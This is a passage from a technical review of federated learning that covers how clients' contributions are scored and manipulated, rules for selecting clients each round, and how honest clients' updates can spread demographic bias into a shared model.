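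These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found GTG-Shapley accurate under label noise. They used an easier dataset, at most 20% noise, and different stopping thresholds, and they compared the estimates with exact Shapley values rather than with the amount of noise. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also got useful scores for noisy clients when they calculated the round-by-round values in full. With nine clients whose label noise ranged from none to total, weighting each update by its score gave a lower loss than averaging all updates equally. So the Shapley value itself may be sound here and the sampled estimate too imprecise, at least with the settings Pejo and colleagues chose.

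Scores for the newer qualities can be even less steady. In Pejo's experiments with 20 non-IID clients on CIFAR-10, the variance of the scores from round to round was 0.00024 for accuracy (a standard deviation of about 0.015), 0.0022 for reliability (about 0.05) and 0.037 for resilience (about 0.19). A resilience score from one round is therefore a very poor predictor of the next. On ADULT the scores barely changed, and Pejo suggests that scoring a single round could be enough when they are this steady.

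One remedy is to average each client's score over many training runs. In *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026), the server picks one of five aggregation rules at random in each round of every run. The paper compares 30 such runs with a simpler method that trains once under each of eight rules and averages the results. Across 324 scenarios, FedRandom's scores varied less in 94% of cases and were closer to the clients' shares of the data in 85%. For the most unequal split and the shortest local training, the average distance from those shares fell from 0.147 to 0.099 on MNIST, but only from 0.245 to 0.214 on CIFAR-10.

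The comparison slightly favors FedRandom because its five rules exclude Krum, which had by far the worst scores in the earlier study, while the simpler approach includes it. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out Krum. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the rules share, and the average reflects a mixture of rules that the operator may not be using. Thirty extra training runs are practical for a few banks with small models, but not for many other federations.

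A less demanding precaution is to score the clients under several random seeds and treat any difference between clients smaller than the spread across seeds as a tie. An operator can also split one client's records at random into two artificial clients. The halves should get about the same score, so any gap between their scores shows how much of a typical difference between clients is noise.

### Clients that manipulate their scores

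If scores affect rewards or selection, clients have a reason to inflate them. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that a client with poor data could do so by sending updates that imitate the expected course of the global model instead of updates learned from its own records. The attack worked against five scoring methods, including leave-one-out and a Shapley-based method, and six existing defences did not stop it. In one experiment with ten clients on a set of small photographs, the client with the lowest score rose to second place. The attack never lowered the global model's accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points compared with honest training, and often raised it, so an operator watching accuracy would have had little reason for suspicion.

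Pejo and colleagues studied a more powerful attacker that sees the other clients' updates before the server combines them and has the server's test data. These assumptions are strong, and the researchers present the attacks as a worst case. On ADULT with IID clients, an attacker that manipulated its updates throughout training more than tripled its GTG-Shapley score. Its leave-one-out score grew about twentyfold, from a very small base.

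The attacker's updates often improved the global model too, because the score rewards improvement. Pejo and colleagues therefore ask whether this should count as an attack. But the attacker tuned its update to the records that the server uses for testing, so the model might do no better on new data. Keeping the test set secret, or changing it between rounds, would make this tuning harder.

The same researchers also tried to lower a competitor's score. This worked best when the clients' data differed, but the attacker lost more of its own score than the victim did. Over many rounds the global model's loss also rose so much that ordinary monitoring would have caught it. Both studies attacked scores for accuracy or loss, and neither tested whether a client could fake a good fairness or resilience score.

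Secure aggregation allows a simpler form of cheating. The server sees only the sum of the updates, so it cannot work out what the model would be without client A's update. Only A can subtract that update, so A has to calculate and report its own leave-one-out score, and nothing stops it from reporting a higher number.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two scores for this setting. One, Fair-Private, averages the leave-one-out score with the gain from the client's update alone, though it still relies on each client to report on itself. For the three clients above, it gives accuracy scores of 0.17, 0.08 and 0.06, very close to the Shapley values. In tests with nine clients, its rank correlation with true Shapley values was between 0.83 and 0.98.

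The method also rescales the scores so that they add up to the model's total score, but this fails for a quality that the clients jointly make worse. In the example, the unscaled fairness scores are −0.115, 0.02 and 0.045, which add up to −0.05. Dividing by that negative sum reverses every sign, so A, the client that harms fairness most, gets the highest score. An operator who uses Fair-Private for fairness can avoid this by leaving out the rescaling.

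The other proposal, Everybody-Else, removes self-assessment. Each client reports how its own update performs alone and how the group performs without it, and the server calculates A's score using only the reports from B and C. A cannot raise its own score with false reports about itself, but it can still lower the others' scores. The method also gives credit to clients that contribute nothing. In a three-client example by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, a client that changes no group's result receives a quarter of the total.

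## Selecting clients for each round

The server can choose which clients train next by their contribution score, speed, current loss or past participation, or it can choose at random.

| Rule | What the server needs to know | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing | represents all clients on average | slow rounds, rare data easily missed |
| Fastest first | processor or connection speed | shorter rounds | the same clients train every time |
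| Highest loss | each candidate's current loss | faster progress, more equal losses | may miss the best average model, favours mislabelled data |
| Highest contribution or reputation | past scores | keeps out poor data | may keep out rare data too |
| Guaranteed participation | past selections | more even turns | has to include slow and poor-quality clients |

### Random and fastest-first selection

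Random selection is the usual baseline because it is unbiased. If the server picks each client with a probability equal to its share of the data and averages the models equally, the expected update is the same as if every client had taken part. Individual rounds can still be unrepresentative. If the server picks five of 50 clients uniformly at random each round, a hospital that holds all the cases of one disease has a 12% chance of not being picked for 20 rounds in a row.

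Random selection also means waiting for slow devices. Zaland, Awaysheh and colleagues (2025), in *Edge AI in Highly Volatile Environments*, compared it with rules that always pick the clients with the fastest processors or the fastest connections. Their server chose 20 of 50 simulated clients in each of 50 rounds. These are the results when speeds stayed fixed and each client held only two classes, with times in thousands of seconds:

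| Dataset | Random | Fastest processors | Fastest connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 31.6%, 25.5 | 29.7%, 17.5 | 28.6%, 21.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 68.1%, 18.5 | 61.6%, 13.4 | 63.3%, 16.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.9%, 18.6 | 16.2%, 15.4 | 24.4%, 16.2 |

Choosing the clients with the fastest processors shortened training by 17% to 31% but lowered accuracy by 2 to 6.5 percentage points, while choosing those with the fastest connections raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than five points. These accuracy differences are weak evidence because the same 20 clients train in every round, which makes the results depend heavily on the classes those clients hold, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. The simulation also assigned speeds at random. In a real federation, slow phones may belong disproportionately to poorer users, so leaving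 them out could affect group fairness, which the study did not measure.

What Zaland and colleagues mean by fairness is participation fairness. They measure it with Jain's index,

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\right)^2}{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the number of times the server has selected client $i$, and $N$ is the number of clients. The index is 1 when everyone has had the same number of turns. When the same 20 of 50 clients train every round it is 0.4, which is what both fastest-first rules scored. Random selection scored between 0.96 and 0.98. The small shortfall is just chance: over 50 rounds a client gets 20 turns on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, which gives an index of 0.97. In a longer run it would approach 1.

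In a second set of experiments, Zaland and colleagues drew new speeds for every client in every round. The fastest-first rules then scored 0.96 to 0.98 as well, because picking the fastest clients now amounted to picking at random. Real devices probably fall in between, since a connection may improve from one hour to the next but an old processor stays slow.

### Guaranteeing participation

A server can keep track of how many turns it owes each client. Zaland and colleagues mention two rules of this kind. RBCS-F uses "virtual queues" to give priority to clients that have taken part less. FairFedCS adjusts each client's chance of selection according to its past participation, its reputation and its contribution to performance. In a typical virtual queue, the server updates a number $Q_i$ for each client after every round:

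$$Q_i \leftarrow \max(Q_i + c - x_i,\ 0),$$

where $c$ is the promised share of rounds and $x_i$ is 1 if client $i$ took part and 0 otherwise. With $c = 0.2$, a client that has just missed five rounds has built up a claim to one full turn. The server then weighs these claims against whatever else it wants, such as speed.

The rules that Zaland and colleagues actually tested are simpler. The first divides a client's speed by one plus its number of past selections, and the second subtracts a multiple of that number from the speed. They call speed "reputation", although it doesn't measure the quality of a client's updates. Both rules are meant to be fair, but with fixed speeds they shared out turns less evenly than random selection did. The first scored 0.82 to 0.90 and the second 0.72 to 0.78, where 1 is perfectly even. The first rule gives clients turns roughly in proportion to their speed,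 so it can't reach 1 unless all speeds are equal. When speeds changed every round, the first rule scored above 0.99 and usually finished sooner than random selection, with similar accuracy. Participation was therefore fair in that setting with little loss of speed or accuracy, but random selection also scored close to 1.

The study included no attacks or mislabelled data. If either is present, guaranteeing every client a turn is a problem unless the operator screens clients first, because malicious clients get turns too.

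### Power-of-choice

Time per round matters less if the server can get by with fewer rounds. Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, proposed choosing clients on which the current global model does badly, since these have the most to teach it. Asking every client for its loss would take too much communication, so their rule, power-of-choice, asks only a sample:

1. The server draws $d$ candidates at random, with larger clients more likely to be among them.
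2. It sends them the current global model, and each candidate reports the model's average loss on its own data.
3. The $m$ candidates with the highest losses train in that round.

If $d = m$, every candidate trains, so the rule is the same as random selection. If $d$ is the total number of clients, the server picks the clients with the highest losses overall.

Cho and colleagues tested the rule on Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, three of which trained in each round. On very unequal data (a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.3$), power-of-choice with $d = 6$ reached 60% accuracy in 89 rounds, compared with 234 for random selection. Its final accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 64.9% for random selection. Even with ten clients per round, random selection reached only 71.2%. A larger $d$ did worse than $d = 6$ on this split but better when the clients' data were more alike.

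### Why the error may not vanish

Favouring high-loss clients changes what the server is minimising, because the selected clients no longer represent all of them. Cho and colleagues prove a bound that shows both effects. Let $F$ be the average loss over all the training data, $F^*$ its lowest possible value, and $w_T$ the global model after $T$ training steps. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_T)] - F^* \;\le\; \frac{1}{T+\gamma}\left(\frac{A}{\bar\rho} + B\right) \;+\; \frac{8L\,\Gamma}{3\mu}\left(\frac{\tilde\rho}{\bar\rho} - 1\right).$$

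$A$, $B$, $\gamma$, $L$ and $\mu$ are positive numbers that do not depend on which clients the rule favours. $\Gamma$ is the average increase in a client's loss when it uses the best global model instead of the best model of its own.

The skew $\rho$ represents the effect of the selection rule. It is the average excess loss of the selected clients divided by that of all clients, where excess loss again means the gap to a client's own best model. The lowest value of the skew across all selections and models is $\bar\rho$, and the highest value it can take at the best global model is $\tilde\rho$.

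Under random selection, $\bar\rho$ and $\tilde\rho$ are both 1, so the second term disappears and the error shrinks towards zero as training continues. A rule with a higher $\bar\rho$ makes part of the first term smaller, so training progresses faster. But if $\tilde\rho$ is larger than $\bar\rho$, the second term is an error floor that stays above zero however long training lasts.

The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the error stays above zero, but a small example shows that it can. Suppose two clients with equal amounts of data train a single parameter $w$. Client A's loss is $w^2$ and client B's is $4(w-3)^2$. In each round the server selects the client with the higher loss, and that client then takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05.

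| Round | Client selected | $w$ afterwards | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0 | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| 1 | B | 1.20 | 1.44 | 12.96 | 7.20 |
| 2 | B | 1.92 | 3.69 | 4.67 | 4.18 |
| 3 | B | 2.35 | 5.53 | 1.68 | 3.61 |
| 4 | A | 2.12 | 4.48 | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| 5 | A | 1.91 | 3.63 | 4.80 | 4.21 |

Progress is fast at first. After two rounds $w$ is 1.92, whereas random selection would on average have reached only 1.05, because it would have selected A half the time. The average loss has its minimum of 3.6 at $w = 2.4$. The model nearly gets there in round 3, but A then has the higher loss, so the server selects A and the model moves away. If the steps kept shrinking, $w$ would settle at 2, where both clients have a loss of 4. The error floor is therefore 4 − 3.6 = 0.4. With random selection and the same shrinking steps, $w$ would approach 2.4.

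The bound doesn't help estimate this floor, because client A is a possible selection and has zero loss at $w = 0$, which makes $\bar\rho$ zero and the bound infinite. The proof also assumes that every client's loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which is not true of neural networks. In experiments, Cho and colleagues saw a slightly higher floor for large $d$ on simple synthetic problems. They saw little or no sign of one for small $d$, possibly because the clients' losses become more alike during training.

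### Highest loss and client fairness

Whether the floor counts as a fault depends on the goal. At $w = 2.4$, client A has a loss of 5.76 and client B has a loss of 1.44, while at $w = 2$ their losses are equal. Like loss-based weighting rules, highest-loss selection traded some average performance for fairness among clients.

This has some experimental support. *Bandit-based Communication-Efficient Client Selection Strategies for Federated Learning* (Cho, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applied Jain's index to the clients' final losses instead of their numbers of turns. With 30 clients and synthetic data, power-of-choice scored 0.75, 0.89 and 0.91 when one, two or three clients trained per round, compared with 0.43, 0.29 and 0.66 for random selection. However, an untrained model that performs equally badly for every client would also score close to 1.

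The same paper looked at ways to avoid polling candidates. One is to use the loss each client reported when it last trained. This had worked well in the original Fashion-MNIST experiments, but on the synthetic data it did worse than random selection because the old losses were out of date. The paper's alternative, UCB-CS, averages each client's past losses, giving less weight to older ones, and adds a bonus for clients that have not trained recently. It reduced the training loss even faster than power-of-choice, with no visible error floor. Its fairness scores were lower, at 0.61, 0.61 and 0.65, and the last is no better than random selection's.

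A high loss can also come from bad data. If a client's labels are wrong, a good model won't fit them, so the client's loss stays high and the server keeps selecting it. The server can't distinguish this client by loss alone from a client whose data include a rare disease that the model has not yet learned. Cho, Wang and Joshi suggest capping the loss as a possible remedy but do not test it.

### Clients with rare data

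Selecting clients by contribution score should at least avoid mislabelled data. But it may also pass over rare-data clients, which hold most or all of the examples of some class and which the papers call Mavericks. *Is Shapley Value fair?* makes this case mainly for the early rounds of training, roughly as follows.

- It is enough to show that a rare-data client scores low in a typical group.
- The first reason is size. If a client holds more than half the data, the paper treats the model that remains without it as close to random and concludes that its score is "highly likely" to be no higher than an ordinary client's. This step is heuristic. The remaining model is just the average of the other clients' models, and there is no general reason for it to be random.
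- The second reason is the data mix. The paper assumes that removing a rare-data client changes the model's predictions more than removing an ordinary client does. From this it derives that the loss is higher without the rare-data client. It does not prove the assumption.
- When the client is the first to join, it has to be judged on its own model, which knows only one class. This step is plausible: with ten equally common classes, such a model gets at most 10% of the answers right.
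- Later in training the scores even out, but the paper still considers this unfair because the rare-data client contributed more records, which again takes dataset size as the standard.

The signs are also inconsistent. The paper defines a client's influence as the loss with the client minus the loss without it, so a lower number should mean a more useful client, but the paper then treats a lower number as a smaller contribution. If removing the rare-data client raises the loss more, as stated in the second reason, that client should get more credit than an ordinary one. The derivation therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim.

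The experiments support the claim better. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the Shapley values of a single rare-data client were below average early on and roughly average later. With two or three such clients, the values were close to average. Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, also found that a rare-data client among five earned considerably less than the others on average, even though including it made the model more accurate.

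Selecting the client with rare data every time can also harm the model. *Is Shapley Value fair?* tested this with a client that held all the pictures of trousers. The model did better than under random selection at first but worse in the long run, because the client had more data than all the other selected clients combined and skewed the model towards trousers.

### FedEMD and class-by-class scores

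FedEMD, the selection rule proposed in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, picks rare-data clients often at the start and less often later. Each client reports once how many examples of each class it has. The server then computes two distances for client $k$, both using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability one would have to shift to turn one distribution into another. $g_k$ is the distance from the client's class mix to that of all clients together, and $c_k$ is the distance to the mix of the data selected so far. In round $t$ the chance of selection is proportional to

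$$\exp(\alpha\, g_k - t\beta\, c_k).$$

The first term gives unusual clients an advantage early on. The second term grows with each round and eventually outweighs the first. With the recommended settings for Fashion-MNIST ($\alpha = 0.15$, $\beta = 0.0015$), the two cancel out at round 100 if both distances are equal, and after that an unusual class mix counts against a client.

The paper tested FedEMD with 50 clients, one of which held all the data for one class, and selected five clients per round. It counted the rounds needed to reach 99% of the best accuracy achieved with random selection. With FedAvg, FedEMD needed 40 rounds on MNIST and 107 on CIFAR-10, while random selection needed 72 and 143. The paper claims convergence "at least 26.9%" faster than existing methods, but this figure matches the average reduction in rounds over four datasets against a single method, apparently FedProx,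 rather than the minimum. The individual reductions against that method range from 13% to 47%. Against the fastest competing method on each dataset, they range from 11% to 38%.

FedEMD does not measure contribution or any of the four senses of fairness. It also relies on clients to report honestly, so a client could train more often in the early rounds by falsely claiming to hold a rare class.

Yang and colleagues fix the scores instead. Their method, FedMS, computes a separate Shapley value for each class, using the model's accuracy on that class, and gives more weight to classes on which the model is doing badly. If $a_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$, the weight of that class is

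$$\beta_c = \frac{\exp\bigl((1-a_c)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl((1-a_j)/\tau\bigr)},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the hardest classes. Suppose the model gets 90% right on nine common classes and 10% on a rare one. A rare-data client's update adds 0.40 to the accuracy on the rare class and takes 0.05 off each of the others. Overall accuracy falls by 0.005, so an ordinary score would count the update as harmful. With $\tau = 1$ the rare class gets a weight of 0.20 instead of 0.10, and the weighted effect is a gain of about 0.04.

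The server selects clients with higher scores more often. After the selected clients train, the server combines only the updates from the group of them that performs best on the server's own test data. Yang and colleagues tested this with 50 clients, five per round. Two of the clients each held one class that no other client had.

| Selection rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.8% | 60.9% |
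| Power-of-choice | 74.5% | 61.7% |
| FedEMD | 73.8% | 62.7% |
| FedMS | 82.9% | 64.8% |

A model that never recognises two of the ten digits can reach at most about 80% accuracy on MNIST. FedMS is the only rule that scores higher, so its model must have learned something about the rare digits. The final step of discarding unhelpful updates may account for part of the gain, and the paper does not separate its effect from that of the scores. The server also needs test examples of the rare classes, which may be hard to get if only one client has any. Yang and colleagues leave attacks to future work, including those by attackers who pose as clients with rare data.

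### Reputation under poor data and attacks

Reputation rules turn a client's scores from past rounds into a running total. *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (Fei, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) proposes SBRO-FL, in which clients name a price for taking part and the server has a fixed budget. After each round, a client with a positive Shapley value gains reputation, and it gains more if its price was low relative to its contribution. A client with a zero or negative value loses reputation, and the penalty grows if this keeps happening. The server then chooses the group with the highest total reputation score that fits within its budget. It halves a client's score for each of the last five rounds in which the client took part, so that others get a chance.

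The researchers adjust reputation with a formula inspired by prospect theory, a psychological theory in which losses weigh more than gains. As printed, the formula gives clients below the average reputation a positive score that rises the further below average they are, so anyone implementing it should check the sign.

Fei and colleagues tested SBRO-FL with 40 clients, of which 32 had 60% to 90% of their labels wrong. The budget paid for about four clients per round. In a second test, the clients with the worst data asked the lowest prices. These are average accuracies over four image datasets:

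| Selection rule | Unrelated prices | Bad data offered cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| SBRO-FL | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Random within the budget | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| All clients, no budget | 65.4% | 65.1% |
| Random among clients with correct labels | 78.2% | 78.1% |

SBRO-FL's accuracy came within two points of that of a server given a list of the clients with correct labels in advance, and low prices did not lead it to favour clients with mislabelled data. Robustness here means accuracy despite mislabelled data and misleading prices. Fei and colleagues did not test manipulated updates, input noise or adversarial examples, and they did not measure fairness of any kind. They also did not compare SBRO-FL with another reputation rule, so a much simpler quality check might have worked as well.

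The lack of tests on rare data is the larger gap. The researchers divided the images among clients at random, so no client had a class to itself. A client with rare data whose Shapley value was negative in the early rounds would lose reputation, just as a client with mislabelled data does, and might not be selected again until much later. Class-by-class scores could help, but neither paper reports a test of the combination.

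Kahenga, Bagula and colleagues (2025), in *FedFiTS*, had hospitals in mind. Their rule gives client $k$ the score

$$\alpha q_k + (1-\alpha)\theta_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the client's share of all training examples and $\theta_k$ is higher when the global and local models have high accuracy and low loss on the client's own data. Clients whose score is above a threshold, set somewhat below the average, form a team that trains for several rounds. The server reassesses all clients when the team's performance falls or its time is up. The paper calls $q_k$ "data quality", but it measures only quantity. It also matters very little in a large federation: with 100 equal clients it is 0.01, while $\theta_k$ can reach about 1.57.

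FedFiTS therefore favours clients on which the model already does well, whereas power-of-choice favours those on which it does badly. FedFiTS's preference should help against corrupted data. On chest X-rays divided among 156 clients, with some clients' contributions poisoned, FedFiTS reached 94.0% accuracy, while random selection and power-of-choice both reached 91.3%. The comparison is a weak test of power-of-choice, which kept 113 of its 124 candidates. Clients also calculate $\theta_k$ themselves, so an attacker could report a false value.

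The same preference could harm client fairness, because an honest hospital with unusual patients may fall below the threshold. Kahenga and colleagues measured fairness as the percentage of clients that the server selected at least once, which was 82% for the best version of FedFiTS, 52% for power-of-choice and 45% for FedAvg. These figures are hard to reconcile with the algorithm, in which every client trains and contributes in the first round. The measure is also lenient, because it treats a client selected once the same as one selected a hundred times. They did not measure accuracy across clients or groups.

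Kahenga and colleagues also did not test client dropout, although unreliable clients are one of the problems they set out to solve. They simulated unreliability by poisoning data and models. Clients in SBRO-FL always finished their rounds too, and Zaland and colleagues varied their clients' speed but had none drop out. The closest test is an older one by Cho and colleagues. They split 100 clients into two groups that were available in alternate rounds, as if they were in different time zones, and left out a random tenth of the available group each time. Power-of-choice still beat random selection by about ten percentage points, but no client failed after the server had selected it.

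## Finding honest clients whose updates spread bias

A client can hold correctly labelled data, follow the protocol honestly and still make the shared model less fair. Quality checks based on accuracy won't find such a client, because its updates may well improve accuracy. Clients can also spread bias on purpose, which *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) treats separately from unintentional bias. *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (Chang and Shokri, 2023) is the most detailed study of the honest case.

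### Training alone, on pooled data, or in a federation

Chang and Shokri trained models on the same records in three ways: each client alone, one model on everyone's pooled data, and all clients together under FedAvg, with every client taking part in every round. Most of the data came from the US census, with 51 clients representing the 50 states and Puerto Rico. Each client had 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance, or had a job. In a fourth task, they predicted whether a celebrity was young from CelebA photographs, which were divided among clients at random.

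The main fairness measure was the equalized-odds gap. It is the largest difference between groups, for either true label, in how often the model gives the favourable answer. It therefore covers false positive rates as well as the true positive rates in the EOD. On the ten loan applications used earlier, it is 0.5, the same size as the EOD. Each figure below is an average over the clients' own test records and five training runs.

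| Task, attribute | Accuracy: alone | Pooled | Federated | Gap: alone | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | .738 | .787 | .785 | .506 | .478 | .514 |
| Income, sex | .738 | .787 | .785 | .146 | .177 | .198 |
| Health insurance, race | .683 | .714 | .709 | .226 | .170 | .161 |
| Health insurance, sex | .683 | .714 | .709 | .042 | .034 | .029 |
| Employment, race | .759 | .824 | .823 | .374 | .243 | .237 |
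| Employment, sex | .759 | .824 | .823 | .092 | .059 | .059 |
| CelebA age, sex | .812 | .852 | .863 | .219 | .222 | .264 |

Federated training made the models more accurate on every task. It widened the gap in three of the seven rows and narrowed it in the other four, and the demographic parity gap moved in the same direction each time. One of the three increases, for income and race, is only .008, well within the variation between runs. The race gaps are also hard to measure because each is the largest difference among nine racial groups, some of which must have very few members in a state's 2,000 test records.

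That leaves two clear cases of harm, income by sex and CelebA. For income, the gap rose by .052 compared with training alone, but pooling the data also raised it by .031, so more than half of the increase may come from learning on more data. Chang and Shokri attribute the rest to the federated learning algorithm. The evidence for that is stronger on CelebA, where pooling hardly changed the gap and federated training widened it to .264. On health insurance and employment, the federated models were about as fair as the pooled ones.

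Switching to a different algorithm doesn't necessarily help either. On the income task, four alternatives to FedAvg (FedNova, FedOpt, FedProx and Mime) all gave gaps between the sexes of about .20. A fifth, Scaffold, reduced the gap to .099, but its accuracy was .695, worse than training alone.

### How averaging passes bias on

In the census experiments, sex and race were columns in the data. Chang and Shokri estimated how much each column contributed to the income predictions and found that the sex column raised men's scores and lowered women's, while the other columns contributed about equally for both. Most of the gap therefore came from the model using sex directly, not from differences in education or working hours.

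In a neural network, the first layer multiplies each input by a set of parameters, so the larger the parameters attached to sex, the more sex can affect the answer. A client is called biased here if its own model, trained alone, has a large gap. These parameters grew when the most biased client trained locally and shrank when the least biased client did. The least biased client's gap also narrowed during its training, but averaging with the other clients then undid the improvement.

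A minority of clients can make the shared model more biased if their updates are large enough. Suppose ten clients have equal weights, and a single parameter controls how much the model relies on sex. Two biased clients raise it by 0.50 each, and the other eight lower it by 0.05 each. The average change is (2 × 0.50 − 8 × 0.05) / 10 = +0.06, so all ten clients receive a model that relies more on sex than before.

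All the census clients had the same number of training records, so dataset size did not cause this. The problem differs from what Taik and colleagues call aggregation bias, in which dominant clients outweigh small ones.

The strongest evidence for the mechanism is an intervention. On the income task, 104 of the network's 1,792 parameters were attached to the sex column. Chang and Shokri multiplied them by different factors after training:

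| Change to the 104 parameters | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | .785 | .198 | .217 |
| a tenth of their size | .779 | .05 | .067 |
| ten times their size | .67 | .96 | .78 |

Rescaling the other first-layer parameters had little effect on the gap. An operator could therefore remove most of the gap on this task without retraining the model or excluding any clients, though accuracy would fall by 0.6 percentage points.

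This repair works only if the sensitive attribute is an input. Many lenders are not allowed to use sex or race as inputs, but a model can still infer them from related columns, such as a postcode. Chang and Shokri leave that case to future work. CelebA's photographs have no sex column either, so the mechanism has not been shown for that dataset, even though it is the clearest example of a federated model with a wider gap than a model trained on pooled data.

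Changing the local training also helps. In one method, each client gives more weight to some of its own training records so that the favourable label is no longer associated with one sex. This reduced the income gap by sex from .198 to .045, while accuracy fell from .785 to .781. The method improved women's results partly by worsening men's, and the race gap stayed at about .52. Reweighting by race instead narrowed the race gap to .367 and left the sex gap unchanged. Ordinary training therefore caused most of the conflict between accuracy and fairness by sex here, but correcting only for sex does little for a client that needs fairness by race.

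### Which clients gain and which lose

The more biased a client was when training alone, the more its gap narrowed when it joined the federation. Clients that had been fairly unbiased received a worse model than their own. On the income task, the gap between sexes widened for most clients, although nearly all gained accuracy.

Chang and Shokri report a strong correlation between a client's original gap and its improvement from joining, and treat it as a sign that bias spreads. But the improvement is the original gap minus the new one, so the two would be correlated anyway. If the shared model had a gap of 0.20 at every client, a gap that started at 0.35 would shrink by 0.15 and one that started at 0.05 would grow by 0.15. The correlation would be perfect even if no client had influenced another. The correlation does show which clients have a reason to leave, but evidence that bias spreads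 has to come from the clients' updates.

### Auditing each client's influence

Chang and Shokri get that evidence from a leave-one-out score for fairness, computed for each pair of clients. Let $\theta_t$ be the global model after round $t$, $\theta_{t,-i}$ the model the server would have built without client $i$'s update, and $\Delta(\theta, D_j)$ the fairness gap of a model on client $j$'s data. The influence of $i$ on $j$ over $T$ rounds is

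$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\Delta(\theta_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(\theta_t, D_j)\bigr].$$

If a hospital's gap is 0.20 with everyone's updates and 0.17 without the update from client A, then A's influence on that hospital for the round is −0.03. A negative number means that A makes the model less fair there.

On the income task, clients that were more biased when trained alone had a more negative average influence on the others. The harm from the five most biased clients kept accumulating throughout training. This is better evidence than the earlier correlation because the influence formula doesn't include the client's original gap. Like other round-by-round scores, the influence score can't replace retraining without those clients, which the paper doesn't report doing.

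To run this audit, a server needs the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. It also needs test records from each client with the sensitive attribute and, for equalized odds but not the demographic parity gap, the true labels. Clients will rarely hand over such records, but the server can send them the models to test instead. With 51 clients, each would test 52 models per round (the full model and 51 that each leave out one client). That is easy for a network with 1,792 parameters. For a large model, the server could audit a sample of rounds.

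Clients that test the models themselves could report false gaps, so the audit is best suited to federations whose members trust one another or accept outside inspection. The results also depend on having enough people from each group. In a hospital with six patients from a minority group, one changed prediction could move the gap by 17 points or more.

The server can use simpler checks to decide which clients to audit first. It can ask each client for the gap of a model trained only on that client's data. This gap was strongly correlated with the client's influence on others. If the sensitive attribute is an input, the server can also look at the parameters attached to it in each client's update, which requires no test data. These parameters tended to be larger for more biased clients, but the correlation was moderate.

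A large negative influence doesn't show whether a client meant harm. It also isn't enough reason to exclude the client, since the most biased clients benefit most from joining, and their records may include people missing from the other clients' data. *FairFedMed* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, offers a little evidence on the effect of leaving clients out. Training on eye images from only two of three clients at a time slightly affected fairness and the results for some groups, while overall accuracy stayed similar. *FairFedMed* recommends including all three, but it did not use bias to choose which clients to leave out.

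### Evidence from other federations

*Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (Makhija, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect with three clients on the ADULT census data, where one client's demographic parity gap widened after it received the averaged model. The paper's method, EquiFL, adds a fairness penalty to local training. To try to stop bias from returning with the global model, clients keep their own final layer and their own constant offsets in every layer, and copy only the remaining parameters from the server.

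Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested EquiFL independently in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*. On ADULT, it reduced the average gap within clients from .287 to .053, but accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.0%. On public health insurance data from the 50 states, the gap fell from .103 to .051 and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. These tests don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the parameters that clients keep.

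Chang and Shokri got a less encouraging result on real hospital data when they trained models to diagnose skin lesions with images from four medical centres. At every centre, FedAvg lowered accuracy by 6 to 18 points compared with training alone, and widened the accuracy gap between the sexes. At one centre the gap rose from .06 to .13. The results varied a lot between runs, and the centres' different mixes of diagnoses may have made training unstable. Since accuracy and fairness both fell, this was a failure of training rather than a trade-off.

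There is less direct evidence for large pretrained models. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) warns that averaging updates from clients with different biases could make such a model more biased than it was before federated adaptation, and that privacy protections would make this hard to detect. Its test for amplification compares the gap between groups before and after adaptation. This is a useful addition to the influence audit because it shows whether there is a problem before anyone looks for the clients causing it.

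### Fair overall but unfair at each client

The results so far concern the gap within each client, but a server that tests the model on all clients' records together may find a different gap. The two banks described earlier were fair internally but not overall. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) gives an example of the reverse. In it, two banks have equal numbers of male and female customers. The model approves only men at the first bank and only women at the second. Half of all men and half of all women get a loan, so the overall gap is zero, yet the gap within each bank is as large as it can be.

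They explain the difference with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. With $Z$ for the sensitive attribute, $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $S$ for the client,

$$I(Z;\hat Y) = U + R, \qquad I(Z;\hat Y \mid S) = U + M.$$

The first quantity is the overall disparity and the second is the disparity within clients. $U$ is the part they share. $R$ arises when groups are concentrated at clients that the model treats differently, and fixing each client separately won't remove it. $M$ consists of biases that cancel out across clients, so a check on the pooled records can't detect them.

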